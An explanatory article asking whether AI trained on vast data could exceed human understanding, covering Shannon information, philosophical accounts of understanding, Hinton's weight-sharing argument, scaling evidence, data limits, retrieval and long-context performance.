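# Would AI with access to vast data come to exceed human understanding? Why information is not the same as understanding

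## What is the claim, and what do "information" and "understanding" mean in it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now learn from very large collections of text, images and other records. The best known are language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A large language model is trained on more text than a person could read in a hundred lifetimes. Some people infer that such a system, with access to everything on record and no need to sleep, must eventually understand more than any human, and that this would make it powerful and perhaps dangerous. Others reply that accumulating information does not by itself produce understanding.

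People who disagree about whether AI could exceed human understanding often use "information" and "understanding" in different senses, so part of their dispute is about words rather than machines. "Information" has a precise meaning in engineering and a loose one in ordinary speech, and philosophers have several competing accounts of understanding.

### The argument in five steps

Laid out in order, the claim is this:

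1. An AI can have access to nearly all recorded information, continuously.
2. It can absorb what it has access to.
3. Absorbing it yields understanding.
4. The understanding that results exceeds human understanding.
5. Superior understanding gives superior power.

Each step can fail while the rest hold, as examples from medicine show. Access may be narrower than it sounds, because nurses notice a great deal that nobody writes down and hospitals keep most patient records closed. A system may be able to search every medical journal without having learned anything from them. It may have memorized nearly all of their contents and still not understand an illness that does not match the descriptions. It may understand illness well, but no better than a good specialist. And a system that understood illness better than every specialist could still do little in a town with no drugs and no operating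 theatre.

Because the conclusion needs all five steps, moderate doubts add up. As an illustration, someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, should give all five together about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even if a step fails, AI could still be powerful without understanding. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) considers a hypothetical system that only predicts, and grants that it would have a very significant impact on science, although scientists would not be satisfied with it.

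Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives the best-known defence of the middle steps. He bases it on how easily digital copies of a model can share what they learn. An AI could "exceed human understanding" in two senses. It could understand more subjects than people do, or the same subjects better, in ways that people could follow if someone explained them, as a specialist understands more than a medical student. Or it could understand things that people cannot grasp, however patiently they are explained.

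Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give a reason to expect something at least close to the stronger possibility. They argue that human understanding takes the form it does partly for social reasons. People have to show one another quickly that they understand, so that others can trust them, and they have to pass on what they understand by talking, which conveys only a little at a time. Both pressures favour a few principles that a teacher can state in one sitting. A system trained only for accurate prediction is under neither pressure, and Queloz and Beckmann expect it to drift towards "opaque understanding", in which it predicts very well by means too complicated for people to follow. Such understanding is not necessarily beyond human reach, since people might be able to work out those means with years of effort.

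The claim also depends on whether "human understanding" means one person's understanding or humanity's. The medical profession, with its specialists, journals and trials, covers vastly more of medicine than any one doctor does. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes the same point about science in general, where no one individual holds the understanding. Exceeding one person is much easier than exceeding humanity with its institutions, so an argument that an AI will do the first does not by itself show that it will do the second.

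Comparing how well two agents understand also requires specifying what they are supposed to understand. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds a formal logic for expressing that one agent understands why something is true better than another does, and each comparison specifies the thing to be explained. Understanding comes in degrees, and the standard depends on the setting. A child who answers that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth in orbit understands by the standards of a classroom but not by those of an astrophysics seminar. An AI could understand the answer to one question better than any human and the answer to another less well than a ten-year-old.

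### A doctor and a complete medical library

Suppose a doctor has every medical textbook, trial report and case history ever published. Her patient is thirty weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of the abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and a blood pressure of 162 over 98. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) takes this patient from an experiment on a language model.

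Data are recorded symbols or measurements, whether or not anyone looks at them. The print on the library's pages is data, and so is the blood pressure reading. A second copy of the library would double the data.

Information, in the sense that the mathematician Claude Shannon gave the word in the 1940s, is what data rule out, measured in bits. Suppose eight conditions fit a patient equally well. A test result that rules out four of them carries one bit, and a result that rules out all but one carries three. In general, an outcome that had probability *p* beforehand carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the more surprising the outcome, the more information it carries. Bits don't measure meaning or importance. A page of random letters carries more bits than a page of a textbook, because each letter is harder to guess. So knowing that an AI has access to an enormous amount of information, in this sense,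 doesn't tell us how much of it is worth having.

When the doctor looks up the signs and learns that they point to preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, she gains knowledge, which is a truth she holds on good grounds. Knowledge can be easy to acquire and can consist of a single fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that someone can know that it is raining and know almost nothing about why.

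To understand preeclampsia, the doctor must also grasp how its parts depend on one another: how trouble that begins in the placenta harms blood vessels around the body, and how this shows up in the liver, the head and the blood pressure. She can then say what would happen if something changed, for example that drugs to lower the blood pressure would reduce the risk of a stroke but not end the disorder, while delivering the baby and the placenta normally would. Wei repeats philosophers' stock example of knowledge without this grasp. A child whose parents tell him that faulty wiring burned the house down knows why it burned down but can't explain how wiring starts a fire.

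Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can be passed on in words. The classicist Myles Burnyeat held that telling people things passes on knowledge but does not pass on understanding in the same way. The philosopher Alison Hills gives a reason: understanding is an ability, and abilities are hard to hand over. Stephen Grimm disagrees. If someone arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, based on such cases, that words can pass on understanding when the listener already has the right concepts. If that is right, whether a reader understands what they absorb depends on what they bring to the text or can build along the way, rather than on how much they read.

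The feeling of understanding is also a poor guide to whether someone understands. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people commonly think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are often very wrong. A fluent, confident explanation is weak evidence of understanding in a person, and there is no reason to treat it as stronger evidence in a machine.

The doctor still has to decide whether to deliver the baby now, ten weeks early, or wait. Delivering now exposes the baby to the risks of a very premature birth, but if the doctor waits, the mother may have a seizure. Guidelines narrow the choice, but the doctor can't learn from them what this patient's tests will show next Tuesday or how she weighs the two dangers. The library holds records of thousands of such decisions, but not of this one. Judgement is deciding well what matters and what to do when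 the evidence is incomplete and no rule settles the matter.

### How a language model gets its information

A language model gets information in three ways, and they bear differently on the argument.

Most of it comes from training on text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the procedure. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then slightly changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, so that the token that did come next would have been a little more probable. In effect, the program reduces the average of log(1/*p*) over the real next tokens, which is Shannon's measure of surprise again. Nobody has to label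 the text, so developers can use much of the public internet and large collections of books. Many current models also take in images, sound and video as tokens. After training, whatever the model has kept from this data is in its weights.

The model also gets information from practice with rewards. In one version, people rate its answers, and further training makes the better-rated kind more likely. In another, the model writes out intermediate steps to solve problems that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. Some of the information from practice was not in any library, because it concerns which of the model's own attempts work rather than what other people tried.

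Finally, the model receives text while it is working, such as the user's question, a document, or the results of a web search. This text, called the context, can change the answer completely, but it does not change the weights, so the model is the same afterwards. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) warns against confusing a model with the product around it, which may include search tools, document retrieval and an external memory. The warning applies to the first two steps of the argument, because people who picture an AI with constant access to everything are mostly picturing search results in the context, while lasting absorption happens in the weights. The doctor also has both her years of training and the book open on her desk, but unlike the model, she may still remember next month what she read in the book.

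### Four accounts of understanding

The working definition above treats understanding as a grasp of how things depend on one another, shown by explaining, handling new cases and saying what would happen if something changed. It borrows from four philosophical accounts. Queloz and Beckmann match each account to a question a doctor might ask about an AI's diagnosis when deciding whether to trust it.

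She might ask whether the diagnosis depends on the things that make a difference to the disease. James Woodward and Michael Strevens hold that to understand why something happens is to grasp its causes, the factors that would change the outcome if someone changed them. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces this idea back at least to Aristotle. On this account, a machine would understand preeclampsia if its answers changed with whatever an intervention on the disease would change, and stayed the same when someone altered an irrelevant detail such as the patient's surname. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, adds that one must grasp the correct explanation as well as have it, and that to grasp a property is, roughly, to be able to recognise instances of it. A program that gave the correct causal explanation would not meet this condition if it could not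 recognise the same cause in an unfamiliar patient.

Or she might ask whether the machine would still succeed if circumstances changed. Hills takes understanding to be a cluster of abilities to give the explanation, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. She calls this cluster cognitive control. Henk de Regt, writing about physics, has a more specific test. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that this goes with being able to manipulate a model and predict how its target would behave in hypothetical situations. A simulation that computes blood flow to six decimal places would fail de Regt's test, because exact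 calculation is all it does, while a language model that correctly answers, without any arithmetic, that narrower vessels mean higher pressure would pass, at least on that point. Of the four accounts, this is the easiest to apply to a machine, since one can test abilities from outside.

A third question is whether the machine's answers are consistent with one another. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, describes understanding as seeing how the parts of the world are systematically related, and Catherine Elgin and Jonathan Kvanvig also emphasize connections. By this standard, a machine understands preeclampsia if its diagnosis fits with its answers about the course of the disease, the complications and the treatment. Grimm has since compared what a person grasps in understanding to a mobile map, on which changing one value makes the others move as they should. Kvanvig also allows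 that an accurate, coherent grasp can count as understanding even if it was acquired by luck. If he is right, the fact that a machine learned its connections by guessing the next word is a poor reason to deny that it understands. Other philosophers, including Duncan Pritchard, insist that the grasp must come from a reliable source.

The last account is the one closest to computer science. Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science gives understanding by unifying, so that people have fewer separate facts to accept as brute. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, turns this into a theory of understanding in general. His students, just after cramming for an exam, could perhaps rattle off more facts about logic than he can. He understands logic and they do not, because he can rebuild the proofs from a few rules and a sense of how such proofs go. A fellow student of his once memorised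 an entire proof for speed, and would have been lost had he forgotten a single line. So one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more of the useful information about it from a shorter accurate description. To measure the length, Wilkenfeld adopts a standard formula,

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the general hypothesis and L(D | H) is the length of what remains to be stored about the data once one has the hypothesis. A machine would then understand medicine if it worked out its many answers from a compact set of rules and did not keep each one separately.

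But data can be compressed without being better understood. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations to three laws of planetary motion. Queloz and Beckmann observe that a stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by copying it in shorthand, but nobody would have understood the heavens any better. They conclude that compression is a by-product of understanding, because someone who has a model of how a thing works can predict much of it and need not store what they can predict. Wilkenfeld instead handles such cases by tying his theory to the kinds of compression that people can use. That protects the theory but leaves it unclear whether a machine could count as understanding, since a machine may compress data in ways that no person could.

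The same machine can count as understanding on some of these accounts and not on others. Keller and Eisenmann describe a recent framework by Huili Chen, Grimm and two colleagues that separates ability-based accounts from model-based ones. A system that does well on every test but has no adequate internal picture of the subject may understand it on an ability-based account but not on a model-based one. *Six misconceptions about large language models* attributes functional understanding to language models, meaning roughly that they can use information appropriately across tasks, but not the embodied, experiential kind that humans have.

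Queloz and Beckmann think that a doctor who consults a machine has to ask whether it understands, not just how good its results are. She can learn little about the case on her desk from the machine's score of 95 per cent on a test of diagnosis, because she consulted it about a case that was unusual. To know which past cases resemble this one, she would have to know what causes the disease, which is what she is trying to find out. She therefore needs to know whether the machine's answer follows the structure of the disease or superficial patterns in the wording, and that is again a question about understanding. Researchers have begun to look for the answer inside the models.

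### An early objection and a divided field

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued against the five-step argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), before modern language models existed. In the magazine version, published in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*, he compares the all-knowing AI that people fear to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and calculates the whole future from them. Pinker objects that real knowers have to deal with the messy world one domain at a time. He says they gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and a faster algorithm can't replace that process. "Devouring the information on the internet will not confer omniscience", he writes, because the data are finite and what there is to know is infinite. He later added in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal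 Power of Ideas* that this learning can go only as fast as events in the physical world allow.

The remark about omniscience is true, but an AI could understand more than a person does without being omniscient, since people are far from omniscient themselves. The point about testing matters more, because it bears on whether absorbing a record can yield understanding at all. Still, a medical library is full of other people's tests, and a reader can learn from a trial without having run it, though the library can't supply the result of a trial that nobody has run. Pinker also relied on the AI systems of his day, which he called idiot savants and said did no stepwise or abstract reasoning. That part of his argument no longer holds. Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that consists almost entirely of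 such reasoning.

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 480 specialists in language processing. Of these, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense", and 49 per cent disagreed. This was a modest claim about what is possible in principle, and it did not address whether a model could exceed human understanding.

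Those who agreed could point to test scores, while those who disagreed could point to cases like BERT, an early language model from Google that came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the answer options, such as "not", helped give away the right one. When they rewrote the items to remove the clue, BERT did about as well as random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that many subtler shortcuts remain undetected, and that tests that work for people may fail for machines that can store enormous numbers of correlations.

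They agreed with the sceptics only in part. They described human understanding as relying on small causal models that need little data, and in early 2023 they judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities that come with such models. But they left open the possibility that correlations at a large enough scale might serve the same purpose as these models, or might even support forms of reasoning that people cannot follow. They asked whether it would still make sense, in that case, to call the correlations spurious.

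## Why might an AI that reads everything understand more than any person?

Geoffrey Hinton spent his last years at Google looking for ways to run neural networks on low-power hardware that worked more like a brain. Through that work he became convinced that digital computers have an advantage brains can't match, and this advantage is the basis of his argument that machines could outgrow human understanding.

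### Copies that pool what they learn

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton says that a computer that worked like a brain would need very little power because it would use the quirks of its own hardware. Its connection strengths would therefore be useless in any other machine, and what it had learned would be lost when the hardware failed. A digital computer needs far more power and precisely made parts, but any number of machines can run exactly the same network.

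That allows a kind of sharing that people don't have. Suppose a thousand machines hold copies of one model, with identical weights *w*. Each copy reads different text and works out how it would change its weights in response. The machines then average the thousand proposed changes, and every copy applies the result:

w_new = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw₁₀₀₀) / 1000

After the averaging, the copies are identical again, each carries something from all thousand texts, and the cycle can start over. Averaging works only because a given weight does the same job in every copy. Neurons in two people's heads don't match up like this, so people have to teach instead. The student tries to produce what the teacher would produce, which Hinton calls slow and painful. He thinks this difference is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

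In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of an AI model with a trillion weights share on the order of a trillion bits at a time. A spoken sentence carries about a hundred bits, according to notes on one of his lectures published as *Hinton*. One exchange between copies therefore carries as many bits as ten billion sentences (10¹² / 10²). Someone who spoke a sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 1,600 years to convey that much.

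The ratio compares how much two channels can carry, which is different from how much anyone learns. A page of English contains perhaps three thousand bits of information in Shannon's sense. A copy of a model that reads the page and then sends the other copies a trillion bits of weight changes has not learned a trillion bits from it. It could have sent them the page, which is far shorter, but then each copy would have had to read it. A sentence can also convey more than its hundred bits suggest, because the listener fills in the rest, as when someone who arrives late says only "traffic."

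Developers already train large models in roughly this way, with many machines processing different text and averaging their updates as they go. A job that would take one machine 3,000 years would take ten thousand machines under four months if communication took no time. This sharing is how a model can be trained on so much text, so it isn't a further advantage on top of the reading.

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, has raised the most direct objection. Sharing multiplies only what each copy learns from an experience, which may be far less than a person learns from the same one. Suppose a person learns *h* from an hour of experience and a copy learns *c*. Then *n* copies that each have a different hour of experience learn at most *nc* in total, so they can learn more than the person only if *n* is greater than *h*/*c*. If a copy learns a ten-thousandth of what a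 person does, it takes at least ten thousand copies to match one person.

That figure is plausible. In 2023, the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, pointed out that children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically took a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times the child's total. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* rates teenagers 10,000 times better than Waymo's robot taxis at learning to drive, but only in a headline.

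These comparisons make the gap look wider than it is. A teenager learning to drive has already had sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, and a child learning to talk also sees and handles the things people talk about. Llama 3 was learning law, chemistry and dozens of languages from its tokens, as well as how to speak. But even a much smaller gap would weaken one of Hinton's inferences. In an interview with Scott Pelley, reproduced by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet know far more. This suggested to him that they have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. But they have also read a hundred thousand times as much, so knowing more doesn't show that they learn better from each page.

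Huszár's objection doesn't overturn Hinton's conclusion where experience is plentiful, because developers can make *n* very large. It matters much more where experience is scarce. If medical journals hold forty reports of a rare disease, further copies add nothing once the existing copies have read all forty between them. A good specialist might still learn more from those reports than the copies did.

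### What it takes to predict the next word

Hinton's argument concerns how much a machine can take in. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that predicting text leads to understanding. Suppose a model reads a detective novel full of characters and clues, up to the point on the last page where the detective says "the murderer is" and the next word is a name. To predict that name well, Sutskever argues, the model must have followed the plot.

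If a model cannot tell which of the eight suspects did it, it gives each name a probability of 1/8, and the culprit's name carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise. If the model has solved the crime, the name carries almost none. A computer that used the model's predictions to compress the book would need about the same number of bits to store the name, since standard coding methods use about log₂(1/*p*) bits for a token to which the model gave probability *p*. In Wilkenfeld's formula, these bits belong to L(D | H), what remains to be stated once one has the hypothesis. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, bases his account of AI on this link between prediction and compression. He describes most of the field's techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very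 large body of data.

However, solving the crime improves a model's predictions very little. A novel of 100,000 tokens at about three bits each comes to 300,000 bits, and knowing the murderer saves three of them. Nearly all the savings come from knowing grammar, stock phrases and who is in the room. A model can also predict the name more easily by learning that in such books the murderer is rarely the first person the police arrest. It would then have learned how novelists write without understanding this particular crime. Sutskever's argument works in practice only if tracking who knew what and when improves predictions across millions of texts, so that many small savings add up.

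OpenAI's measurements fit this picture. Pachocki reports the average surprise per token, called log-perplexity or loss, of the company's models on computer code they had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. In 2026, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems that the company had been posing to its systems. If the logarithms are natural, as usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose only from 37 to 47 per cent from GPT-3.5 to the 2026 model. A small improvement in prediction went with a very large change in ability, as one would expect if the easy improvements come first and the remaining ones need reasoning. But the later models had also had more practice at solving problems, so better prediction can't explain all of the change. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure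 of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which loss.

A system trained to predict human writing could in principle surpass the writers, as Yudkowsky argued in 2023 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. A scientist learns the numbers in a paper's results section by running the experiment. Predicting them from the description of the method alone would require knowing more about the subject than the scientist did beforehand. The upper limit on predictive skill is therefore well above human level. Only experiments on trained networks can show how close any of them comes to that limit, and whether it gets there by modelling the subject.

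### Many specialists in one system

Hinton likes to compare an ordinary doctor with one who has seen a hundred million patients. A busy general practitioner who sees 25 patients a day, 220 days a year, will see about 220,000 in forty years, counting repeat visits. A hundred million is about 450 times as many. If a disorder turns up in one consultation in a million, the ordinary doctor will probably never see it, while the other will have seen it about a hundred times and may have noticed what those patients had in common. This depends on the first step of the argument, since most of those records are in closed hospital systems.

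Reading widely could also help an AI combine things that different people know. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one set of medical papers described how fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another described the thick blood of patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn white and numb in the cold. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. After reading both sets of papers, Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients, which no one had proposed in print before, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. A thousand specialisms make 499,500 pairs, far more than the number of people trained in two specialisms.

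The comparison between a model and humanity as a whole is closer here than usual. People collectively know everything in both sets of papers, but that knowledge is split between different people, who communicate at a hundred bits a sentence and mostly don't talk to each other. A single model has both in the same weights. That doesn't guarantee that it will put them together, but it removes one of the reasons people fail to.

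### What has driven the gains so far

If reading more were what made models more capable, then the record should show capability rising with the amount of text. The best single record of capability is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and fits them so that the model's expected score is

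score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI reported in the autumn of 2026. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best.

*4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) gives the usual explanation for AI progress, which is that it results predictably from more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The training sets of language models double in size every eight months, according to figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index cited in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). Computing power has grown and algorithms have improved over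 the same period, so it is hard to tell which of the three caused the progress.

Two developers have since published numbers that help to separate them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss reflects only the first stage of training, on text, and does not depend on the practice with rewards that follows. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, and he set the loss of several models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives these values for OpenAI's models:

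| Model | Loss after training on text | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

By this measure, GPT-4o and o3 had learned the same amount from reading. The 22-point gap between their scores came from what OpenAI did afterwards, above all practice in working through problems step by step. GPT-4.5 had learned more from reading than any of the others and still scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost equal loss and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that capability had risen two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through problems at length, than among other models. Several things changed in the same few months, so Epoch AI could not say how much of this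 difference was due to practice alone.

Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's curve that its progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stage of training. Then the first stage picked up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the curve and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is a measurement artefact. The test set is small and consists of OpenAI's own code, so it measures progress in programming better than progress in medicine or history.

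Loss can fall faster without the models reading more. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities, and Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had generally assumed. Chan and Huamani report a similar finding from outside the company in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the reason.

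Computing power still matters because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. Under that assumption, a company that doubles the computing power it gives to experiments progresses 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast with the same amount of labour.

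Gains credited to "better algorithms" often come partly from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With the 2025 text, a model needed only a twelfth of the computation to do as well as with the 2019 text. The 2025 recipe cut the computation by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. Some of the gain from text came from size, since the 2019 collection held only about nine billion tokens, but much of it came from choosing what to leave out. One later method trains a separate program to predict which pages will improve the model, and drops the others.

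So a small model learned more by not reading everything. Patel and Han doubt that this carries over to the largest models, which have room for almost anything and may do better with a bigger collection of lower quality. They also think their figures understate the benefit of the improved recipes, which mainly helped by making very large training runs possible. Even so, the evidence suggests that capability doesn't simply follow from the quantity of data. Models improved because developers chose text more carefully, got more out of each page, and gave the models problems to practise on.

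### When the text runs out

The supply of text is limited. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public text written by people, adjusted for quality and repetition, is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected developers to have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so reaching 300 trillion would take a 20-fold increase, or a little over four doublings. At eight months per doubling, that would take about three years, until 2027. An AI would then have read everything people have published, and it couldn't keep improving by reading more of the same.

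One of developers' two main answers is synthetic data, text that models write for other models to learn from. Patel and Han say large companies use it widely, but did not test whether it can replace new human text. If it can't, they expect progress in the first stage of training to stall, because "you can only curate a fixed set of data by so much". Whether a model can learn anything new from synthetic data is partly a theoretical question.

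The other answer is to let the system learn from what it does. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning (practice with rewards), argued for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They think human data can take an AI at most to about the level of the people who produced it, and that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from that data. They say an AI trained to reason like the experts of three hundred years ago would have thought about physics in Newton's terms, and that to get further it would have had to make predictions, act, and see what happened. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated a hundred million more, with a program checking each step.

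If Yudkowsky is right about prediction, Silver and Sutton's claim about human data is too strong, since a good enough predictor could outdo the people who wrote the text it learned from. Their positive claim, that AI can improve through practice, has held up well. In 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that practice had made language models as reliable as human experts "given the right feedback loop", but that this had been conclusively shown only in competitive programming and mathematics. The open problems that OpenAI's models have since resolved are also in mathematics.

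Silver and Sutton agree with Pinker that reading is not enough without testing, but unlike him, they think a machine can propose explanations and test them itself. With Hinton's weight-sharing, ten thousand copies can attempt ten thousand different problems and all keep what worked. In mathematics a program can check each attempt in seconds, but for the doctor deciding whether to deliver a baby ten weeks early, each attempt needs a real patient, and the result may take months to appear.

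## Does constant access to new data mean constant learning?

Suppose a journal has just published a trial that changes how doctors should treat preeclampsia, and a hospital wants its AI system to use the result. The system can search for the report when a question comes up, or hold it in context from the start, along with hundreds of others. The developer can also train the model further to incorporate the result into its weights. Only further training changes the model itself, and most products rely on the other two methods.

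### Looking things up

A typical retrieval system cuts documents into passages in advance and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the system converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists, and pastes them into the model's context before the model answers.

Retrieval works well when the answer is already written down somewhere. *Six misconceptions about large language models* cites a test on current facts in which retrieval improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49 per cent. PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads whole scientific papers, was right in 85.2 per cent of the answers it gave to specialist questions. Experts with doctoral-level training, who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions, scored 73.8 per cent.

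After the task, the report stays in the store, where the hospital can correct or replace it in seconds. But the model retains nothing from it, so the software has to find the report again next time, and it will find it only if the question resembles the report. In 1985, a search for treatments for Raynaud's syndrome would probably not have found the papers on fish oil that Swanson connected with the syndrome.

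### Reading a long context

A model that reads the whole collection doesn't need search to find the report, and some models now accept a million tokens at once, about ten novels. But a model may not use all the text it accepts, as Nelson Liu and colleagues showed in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. In the worst cases, with twenty or more documents, GPT-3.5 did worse than when it had no documents and answered from its weights.

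Newer models handle long inputs better, but their accuracy still falls as the input gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length, and most models more often made up answers about things that were not in the documents. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on up to a million tokens. It averaged each model's scores over a range of lengths, and extending that range from 128,000 tokens to a million cut the average score by 24.3 per cent. The loss ranged from 8.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5 per cent for the worst-affected model. Some of the loss is an artefact of the testing, because the testers cut the middle out of any text too long for a model to accept.

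Finding a passage is also one of the easier reading tasks. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on two harder ones. Some tasks required keeping track of a changing state, such as which cup a ball is under after many swaps, and others required inferring a pattern from many observations, such as how a particular chess player chooses moves. At 512,000 tokens, the leading commercial models found facts almost perfectly, but on three of the six tracking tasks they often did no better than simple guessing strategies. Yen and colleagues had told the models not to rely on code, which would have made the tracking easy, so these scores show what the models could do by reading alone. The models' developers have since released stronger ones.

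The pattern-learning results bear more directly on whether access to data leads to learning. Each additional game by the same chess player is more evidence of how that player thinks, so a longer history should make the next move easier to predict. Some models improved at first as the history grew but then got worse, and most failed to use the extra observations. In two of the examples given to one model for predicting market movements, the answer was the last number in the row. The model used that as its rule and ignored the rest of the data. In an experiment on planetary orbits, a shorter context produced a better physical model than a longer one.

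Length is only part of the difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) describes synthetic tasks that all have a context of 128,000 tokens. Several models did well on the easy versions, but scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. In *CL-bench* (2026), models have to learn something from a supplied text and then apply it. The best model on texts of more than 32,000 tokens, GPT-5.1, solved 16.2 per cent of those tasks.

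When a conversation ends, the model loses whatever it worked out from its context, unless software saves it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

### What training leaves in the weights

The effects of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of material, do last. The hospital's model could then use the trial result in every later conversation without looking it up. But a model can use information in its weights far less flexibly than information in its context.

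The best-known evidence is the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues invented facts about fictional people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each. After training on sentences that put the description before the name, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time. When it was given the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1 per cent of the time. For facts trained with the name first, the model, shown only the description, gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

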